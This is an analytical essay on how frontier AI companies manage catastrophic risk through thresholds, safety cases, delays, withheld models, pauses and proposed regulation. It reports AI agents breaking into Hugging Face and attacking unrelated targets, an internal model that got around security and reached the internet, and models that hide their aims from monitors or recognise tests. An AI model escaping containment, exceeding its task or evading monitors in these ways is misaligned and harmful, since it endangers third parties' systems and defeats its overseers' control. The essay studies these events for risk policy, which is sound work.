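With most ordinary products, companies proceed until someone shows danger, but with AI that proof may arrive too late. The usual rule has some merit, because large companies get warnings all the time, most of them probably wrong, and a company that stopped for each one would never release anything. But Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that nobody may be able to get well-grounded answers about the risk of AI helping people make chemical or biological weapons until AI systems that clearly pose that danger already exist.

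Frenkel and colleagues report that months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response. They couldn't have proved that a break-in was coming, but better monitoring would have been a sensible precaution anyway.

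Waiting for proof of danger can be a mistake even when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing one, and delaying its release for more safety work would remove a tenth of that risk. The delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 500 times the cost of the delay. If the delay costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the delay prevents $20 billion of harm on average.

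A company might still refuse to wait, because it counts only its own losses. A company worth $300 billion can't lose much more than that in any catastrophe, so the delay saves it $600 million on average, less than the $1 billion cost. A company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, would save $2.6 billion. It would have a selfish reason to wait if its executives believed the 2 percent figure.

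Nobody knows figures like these accurately, but that is a weaker reason to go ahead than it may seem. If the company thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 3.8 percent, the average is still 2 percent, so the delay is worth just as much. The benefit of the delay is probably harder to estimate than the risk. If waiting removed only a hundredth of the risk, the harm would have to be more than 5,000 times what the company loses by waiting to justify the delay. If a careless rival took the lead in the meantime, waiting could even make a catastrophe more likely.

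### Acting before anyone is sure

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. If a cautious company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can treat the model as having crossed it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, though it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed ASL-3 protections, but that the company had started preparing them because it expected that later models might.

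If this was a false alarm, the burden was fairly small. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of filters that blocked a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected the filters to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions. It also adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. Even if Opus 4 needed none of this, Anthropic would have gained practice before it had a model that did. But it still had to rule out the need for the next level of protection, so the uncertainty it avoided at this threshold could return at the next.

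OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and it also needs adequate safeguards during development.

OpenAI prepared for its first High models in biology in June 2025, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach that level: finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or planning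 and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

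The early warning was right in this case, but one correct warning isn't enough to estimate how often the rule would produce false ones. The precautions were also more expensive than Anthropic's filters. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

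A precaution that lasts until someone can rule out danger may never end. The upper limit of METR's range for Sol, 11,400 hours, would exceed almost any threshold, so a company that always acted on the worst plausible estimate would have to treat Sol as extremely dangerous. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. So evaluators can rule out a danger without a precise measurement, but a company should say beforehand what evidence would be enough.

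Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. OpenAI instead accepted that Astra was Critical, decided that its safeguards were good enough, and released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's approach avoids having to prove that a model is harmless, but the company must then judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, which can be just as unclear. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent might be acceptable if OpenAI's other filters catch most of them, but alarming if the same tricks also get past those filters.

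The more a precaution costs a company, the easier it should be to end. A company can leave a cheap weapons filter running for years. But if it stops training altogether, it should set a date to review the decision and list the results that would let it resume.

### Requiring a safety case

A stricter company would not go ahead until it had a positive argument for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

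A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model won't break into anyone else's systems. The developer could support this with three narrower claims: that the model won't try, that it couldn't get out if it tried, and that monitors would catch it in time. Each would need its own evidence. If each protection failed one time in ten, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But the failures are probably related, since a model that can hide its aims from a test may also be able to hide them from a monitor.

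On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a company should need structured safety documents before it continued any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The post called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

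1. The company documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
5. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds.
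6. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The proposal also covers models that recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often this happens and set levels at which it blocks further progress, and that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It says OpenAI's safety advisory group and a board committee "may" be involved in these decisions, but it is unclear how often they are.

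thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but that they still wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the reliance on lists of risks, presumably because a company can deal with every item on its list and still miss the one that matters. He would also treat any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because failed attempts are some of the best available evidence about a model's tendencies.

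Safety cases are hardest to write when people understand the risks least. A company has to stop if it demands a rigorous argument that nobody knows how to make, but if it accepts a weaker one, it may end up with a convincing document that is wrong, a risk Bowkis and colleagues raised about safety assessments written by AI. OpenAI has chosen weaker documents that it hopes to improve. That is probably better than having none, as long as nobody mistakes them for proof.

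A company also has to know when it needs a new case. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They suggested setting the limits with several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Two companies could therefore have equally dangerous models and disagree about whether either had reached the limit.

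### Releasing early and learning

Karnofsky's Carnegie essay recommends a more experimental approach to risk management. He thinks risk management could take decades to mature enough to give high assurance, so he rejects both delaying AI until then and delaying regulation until then while AI development continues without restrictions.

Karnofsky suggested that companies develop risk policies the way they already develop software, by releasing a rough version, finding out what is wrong with it, and improving it. His main example was the if-then commitment, a promise to add certain protections if a model gains a certain ability. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all described their early versions as preliminary. Critics complained that these were vague, but Karnofsky replied that the realistic alternative was mostly to put off managing the risks. He suggested that critics instead ask how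 often companies revised their policies and whether they eventually answered the questions they had left open. He thought the companies were doing too little by that standard, since few had published updates by December 2024.

This is good advice for writing a first policy, and it helps with ambiguity because a company learns which of its tests are useless by trying to act on them. But a company that is free to revise a policy can also weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. Critics would also need to check what each revision removed, because counting revisions wouldn't show whether the policy had been weakened. Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic are a reason to be wary of his leniency on this point.

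OpenAI applies a similar approach to models and calls it iterative deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests could not detect. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

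David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, thinks the company relies far too much on fixing problems only when they appear. He argues in The Atlantic that this effectively guarantees failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where people plan for breakdowns and build in backups.

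Robinson's objection applies much more to releasing models than to publishing draft policies, because a company can close the gaps in a draft but a released model may do harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI's trial of the long-task model worked because few people were using it and the company could turn it off. The same approach would be much riskier for a model whose first serious failure could be a break-in at a hospital, and it couldn't work for published weights, which nobody can recall.

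### The most optimistic developer

Several companies have to make these decisions at once, and one mistake can harm everyone. Suppose a certain kind of model has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Five developers could build it, and each would go ahead if it estimated the risk at below 10 percent. Their estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

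Any one developer has about a 16 percent chance of getting a risk estimate below its limit, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 8 percent. So more often than not, at least one developer builds a model that is twice as risky as any of them would knowingly accept.

When several developers judge the same risk separately, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead, even if it is neither greedy nor reckless and sets the same limit on acceptable risk as the others. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A company that is less worried than its competitors about a particular danger should therefore consider whether it has made a mistake before deciding that they have.

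Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position pool what they know, defer to the group, or allow for the curse in their own calculations. If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. With a majority vote, it would be about 3 percent. If they couldn't communicate, each would have to lower its limit from 10 percent to about 2 percent just to bring the chance that anyone went ahead back down to 16 percent.

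Pooling companies' risk estimates works this well only if their errors are independent. AI companies use many of the same tests and outside evaluators, so they may all miss the same danger. They also all make money by going ahead, which could bias every estimate downward, and averaging would not remove that shared bias.

### Whose judgement counts

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop "when proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". The word "unacceptable" leaves a lot to the judgement of a company that loses money by waiting. People with a stake in the answer can get it wrong without lying, by asking for one more test after a bad result but stopping after a good one, or by accepting a weak explanation because it lets the launch go ahead.

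Developers sometimes act against their commercial interest. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. But those results were fairly clear, and commercial interest can bias a developer's judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous.

The dissent in OpenAI's proposed procedure remedies this by making someone responsible for finding holes in the argument. OpenAI also reportedly made safety part of performance reviews, which should help if the managers doing the reviews care about safety as much as they care about the release date.

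Vetoes are more powerful, and they reverse the unilateralist's curse because the most pessimistic reviewer decides. If three reviewers had the same limit and the same independent errors as the five developers, they would all approve a model with a 20 percent risk only about 0.4 percent of the time. But they would also all approve a model with a 5 percent risk, which is within their limit, only a third of the time. Reviewers who read the same documents and answer to the same chief executive would agree more often, so their vetoes would block fewer acceptable models but also catch fewer dangerous ones. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

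Outside assessors are more independent of the company's interests, if their contracts allow it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's assessment of Sol. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions in response. But it also said the public shouldn't treat the assessment as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information.

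Apollo Research got somewhat better terms in November. thezvi reports that Apollo will examine four claims meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. But Apollo has no veto, so OpenAI will still decide what to do if one of the claims turns out to be doubtful.

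## Delays, withheld models and pauses that companies have tried alone

A developer that decides it needs more time has to choose what to stop. It might skip a launch event, with almost no effect on its business, or give up its next model, which could put it out of business. The measures below are ordered roughly from least to most commercially harmful.

| Measure | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
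| Less publicity | Flashy demonstrations and papers that show rivals what is possible | Training, research and sales |
| Staged or restricted release | General access to the full model | Access to weaker versions, or access for chosen customers |
| Delayed release | All outside access for a time | Internal use, including work on the next model |
| Wait before research use | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Safety work with the new model, other research with older ones |
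| Delayed training | The start of the next large training run | Sales, smaller experiments and preparation |
| Conditional pause | Training of more powerful models, until a set date or until it is clear that rivals won't follow | Sales of existing models and safety work |
| Indefinite stop | Training of more powerful models, with no planned end | Safety work, and sales for as long as customers want the old models |

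The order is only rough, because the length of a delay matters as much as its kind. Waiting four months to sell a finished model will usually set a developer back more than waiting two weeks to let researchers use it.

The measures also guard against different dangers. Withholding a model with strong hacking skills from the public makes misuse harder, but a company has to hold back its own research or training to slow recursive self-improvement.

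No frontier developer appears to have tried an indefinite stop, or a conditional pause in which it stops first and gives its rivals time to join. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but rewrote that policy in February 2026. In June it discussed a pause that would begin only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together and could verify that they had. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic argued that a lab pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would fall behind while its competitors carried on. Tech Trenches called the joint pause "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

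### Withheld models before 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, is the best-known early case. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text, so it published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. The delay did OpenAI little commercial harm because it had no product to sell. Outside researchers had published their own copy by August, so the delay kept such a model from the public for less than nine months.

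In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude and held it back for more safety testing. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. (TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.) Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

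Anthropic delayed the race by a few months at most. Its rivals had little chance to follow its example, because they could not easily tell a company that was quietly holding back a chatbot from one that didn't have one. But many people who worried about AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and that reputation later helped it to recruit.

A much shorter delay came in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says he told the team to take the time it needed for testing. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model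 was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei still called the decision painful. Delays are easiest to manage when, as here, the worry is specific and a test can settle it within days, which was true of few of the cases in 2026.

### Claude Mythos

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced the model in April and let selected organisations use it, but said it was too dangerous for general release, mainly because of its hacking abilities.

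The magazine article *Mythical monster* reports that partners including Apple, the Linux Foundation, the security firm CrowdStrike and even Google could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered to cover the first $100 million of the costs, but planned to charge five times the price of its earlier Opus model after that. So the restriction protected the public and also introduced large customers to an expensive product.

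In June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to everyone. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* points out that only two months passed between Anthropic calling Mythos too dangerous and selling a version of it, and sympathises with people who call the warnings marketing. The timing fits both explanations, since a company that believed its warnings would also have restricted the model, built safeguards and then released it. A count of the serious flaws that the partners repaired in those months would be more useful, because it would show whether the public benefited from the delay.

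The restriction was also imperfect. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If so, the restriction may have kept most people out without stopping those most determined to get in.

OpenAI did something similar in September, when it limited Astra's strongest cyber tools to a small group of testers. It may have been copying Anthropic, but it had just found Critical cyber capability in Astra in its own tests, which would have been enough reason to restrict access.

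### Pauses after the break-ins

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work because their models had already misbehaved. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in its 31 August post on alignment and security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives the cause of OpenAI's September halt, and KTVU describes the worries that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

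| Measure | Cause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, reported in August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | External cybersecurity tests, and riskier environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training environments |
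| OpenAI, September | An internal model that got around security and reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No length given in OpenAI's later statement |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November |

OpenAI says that its September halt came at "a real competitive cost" but has not quantified it. The visible damage was modest. OpenAI lost weeks of sales of a better model, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on 19 November that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best model on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another.

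Anthropic did not pause its own launches, and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month as OpenAI's halt. It postponed a large training run in October, but said this was to protect against theft. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's example influenced the decision.

A company that cared only about profit might have done most of this too. When a developer's agents break into another firm's computers, the developer faces investigators, possible lawsuits and customers who fear the same could happen to them. Few businesses want to buy a model that ignores its instructions. These halts are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a delay that nobody was demanding. They also necessarily come late, because the company stops only after a break-in.

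### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down before anything worse happened. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group.

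Amodei worried less about the damage done in July than about the same behaviour in a stronger model. He thought that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened outside OpenAI, including at Anthropic, and said every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

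He had thought the pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way, so he compared studying their alignment to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

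This is a good answer to the complaint that a pause just wastes time, but a company could use the same argument to put off slowing down again and again, because next year's models will presumably teach researchers more than this year's. The argument's deadline comes from Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months, which is his own guess.

His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard these would be to verify. In September, Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators and asked for a slowdown that others would share.

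Others besides Altman and Musk supported the idea, at least in public. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that several OpenAI executives had also floated a voluntary slowdown, which the top labs would agree on together if they needed more time to trust their safeguards. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that every new capability could help justify the price.

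### The delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. The company had raised the security and alignment standard it required before training a model of that generation, and had not yet met it. If it is still dissatisfied in January, it will wait longer.

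A good deal of work continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling its models and had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with those launches. Business Today reports more narrowly that Anthropic was holding back some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Amodei called the launch setbacks "costly delays".

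Some of the work Anthropic is doing in the meantime could slow it down for longer than six weeks. Mathur reports that before the company uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses how safe the advance is and how easily people can monitor the resulting model. If Anthropic turned down a more efficient training method because it made the model harder to monitor, it would train every later model less efficiently too.

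Six weeks is about an eighth of the shorter period Amodei asked for in September. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it was a year ago, as METR estimates, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then, though the people working on alignment still get only six weeks.

Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The newsletter accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its October filing. METR's embedded staff could presumably compare the plan with the company's computing records, which would be more reliable than trusting either the essay or the prospectus.

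Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining. That makes it the clearest case of precaution among the training delays of 2026, though not a pure one. A break-in by a rival's model was one of his two original reasons for slowing down, and by November Anthropic faced protests and calls in Washington for new restrictions, although nothing had forced it to delay.

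### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also began experimenting with a delay in the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. During those two weeks, staff can use the model for security and safety research once the company has cleared it for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. UA.News says Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

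The wait costs less than two weeks of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them g times as fast, a wait of w days sets them back by w(1 − 1/g) days:

| Wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

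So the rule slows research little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as AI contributes more, which is when people would most want to slow down. It also limits how often a new model can help build the next one. With a 14-day wait for each model, a company could still go through 26 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, and with 90 days it is four. No company is close to 26 generations a year, so for now the 14 days are mostly useful as practice and as time for testing. Amodei wants the law to impose the longer waits.

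Enforcement is the weak point. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to log which jobs used the new model. The boundary is unclear even to honest staff. For example, a new model that writes better tests for catching deception can probably also write better exercises for reinforcement learning. Independent evaluators could check a sample of the jobs each time, which would at least make careless labelling risky.

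### Two proposals on one day

Amodei doesn't think such voluntary steps are enough, and most of his November essay is about law. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they report serious incidents publicly.
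2. A government agency, or private testers it licenses, tests and audits the models. If the risk is unacceptable, regulators can block a release, internal use or further training.
3. Companies host embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. The responsible agency can extend the wait, and there are narrow exceptions for safety work.
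5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei considered another version of the fifth principle, a limit on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, but he preferred thresholds set by an agency. A computing limit would be easier to measure, but it would slow safe and dangerous projects equally, and companies could partly get around it by finding more efficient methods. Thresholds are based on the danger itself, so they depend on the same uncertain tests that made Astra and Sol hard to judge.

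He also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. thezvi criticized much of the essay but strongly agreed with both points.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. While Amodei is mainly concerned with speed, the OpenAI statement focuses more on how far AI should go at all, and it calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. At the first of OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

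In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman conceded that the proposal was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" and called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal relies on agreement among the labs, doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would verify compliance, and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Amodei would give those jobs to the state.

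The statement committed OpenAI to publishing its perplexity figures over time, despite their commercial sensitivity, but announced no new delay. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. Altman and Brockman also complained that they were increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A company can make that complaint whatever it plans to do. Publishing sensitive figures requires a small commercial sacrifice, so it is slightly better evidence that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did.

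### Rivals and investors

Between late October and 19 November, Google cut Anthropic's lead on the Artificial Analysis index from eight points to four. According to Zvi, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was by then one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's delay can't have caused this. The model it postponed would only have been starting training in November, so customers would not have seen it for some time, and any loss will show up in the 2027 rankings. OpenAI's September halt is a more plausible cause, since it kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market while Google was launching models, though Google must have begun work on those models well before September. The November rankings show that Google kept releasing models quickly while its two main rivals talked about slowing down, but not whether it sped up because of them or is changing its own plans for next year.

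Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. This doesn't show that the market rewards caution, because the October filing had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches reports that MSCI was also adding the shares to its indexes at that day's close, which forced the many funds that copy those indexes to buy. The price was already recovering before Amodei published his essay. It rose about 24 percent, from $73.85 on 25 November, according to the Russian magazine Profile, to $91.88 at the last close before the essay, based on WPXI's figures.

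Some traders may have reacted to what the essay said AI could already do, rather than to its case for slowing AI down. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as the passage drew attention.

### Whether slowing down serves the leaders

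People suspected Anthropic of gaining from its own warnings before any of these pauses. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules written to suit itself. Sacks had an interest in the dispute too, since the administration he worked for wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

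Tech Trenches gives the charge more substance by arguing, as critics of strict security rules do, that a rich company can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a long wait more easily than a small lab can. The newsletter also finds that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come out close to a product launch or a share sale. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had two product launches, a public filing and a stock-market debut between 22 September and 19 November. An essay published on almost any day in that period would have come out within two weeks of one of them.

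Albergotti replies that people like Clark and Amodei aren't faking, and he calls the dispute a real philosophical divide about the nature of the technology. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 supports him, because the company was small, had no lead to protect and probably lost billions by waiting. But people can sincerely believe in a rule that also protects their business, so their sincerity doesn't answer the whole charge.

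The economist Alex Tabarrok has a different reply, according to UA.News. He argues that companies that really shape regulation in their own favour do it slowly, over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is happening in public, in front of voters who distrust the industry. That is a fair point about the essays, but it fits Anthropic's lobbying less well. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been pitching in Congress, and the text then leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

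That is much less strict on Anthropic than what Amodei asked for six weeks later. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have been asking for what it thought Congress would pass. Soon after the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law.

The principles in the essay wouldn't all favour the same companies. Tests and evaluators are largely fixed costs, which weigh more on small firms. A waiting period that applied only to models well beyond any existing model could hurt the leader most, because followers could use the time to catch up. Thresholds that depend on good safeguards would suit the company with the largest safety staff, which may well be Anthropic after its recent transfers. When Congress takes up a bill, Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge by whether its lobbyists push for the longer waits or for the leaked draft.

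## Promises, ownership and law: what can hold a company to restraint

Anthropic's executives could have cancelled their six-week delay the day after announcing it, and nobody outside the company could have stopped them. The same is true of every other pause in 2026. To judge whether a company will still hold back when more money is at stake, rivals, regulators and job applicants can look at what it has promised, who can overrule its executives, and what the law allows.

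### Why promise early

A start-up with no product gives up nothing when it promises to stop training if its models become too dangerous. By the time it has to keep the promise, its next model may be worth billions, and its executives may have persuaded themselves that the promise no longer applies. An early promise therefore makes a difference only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it.

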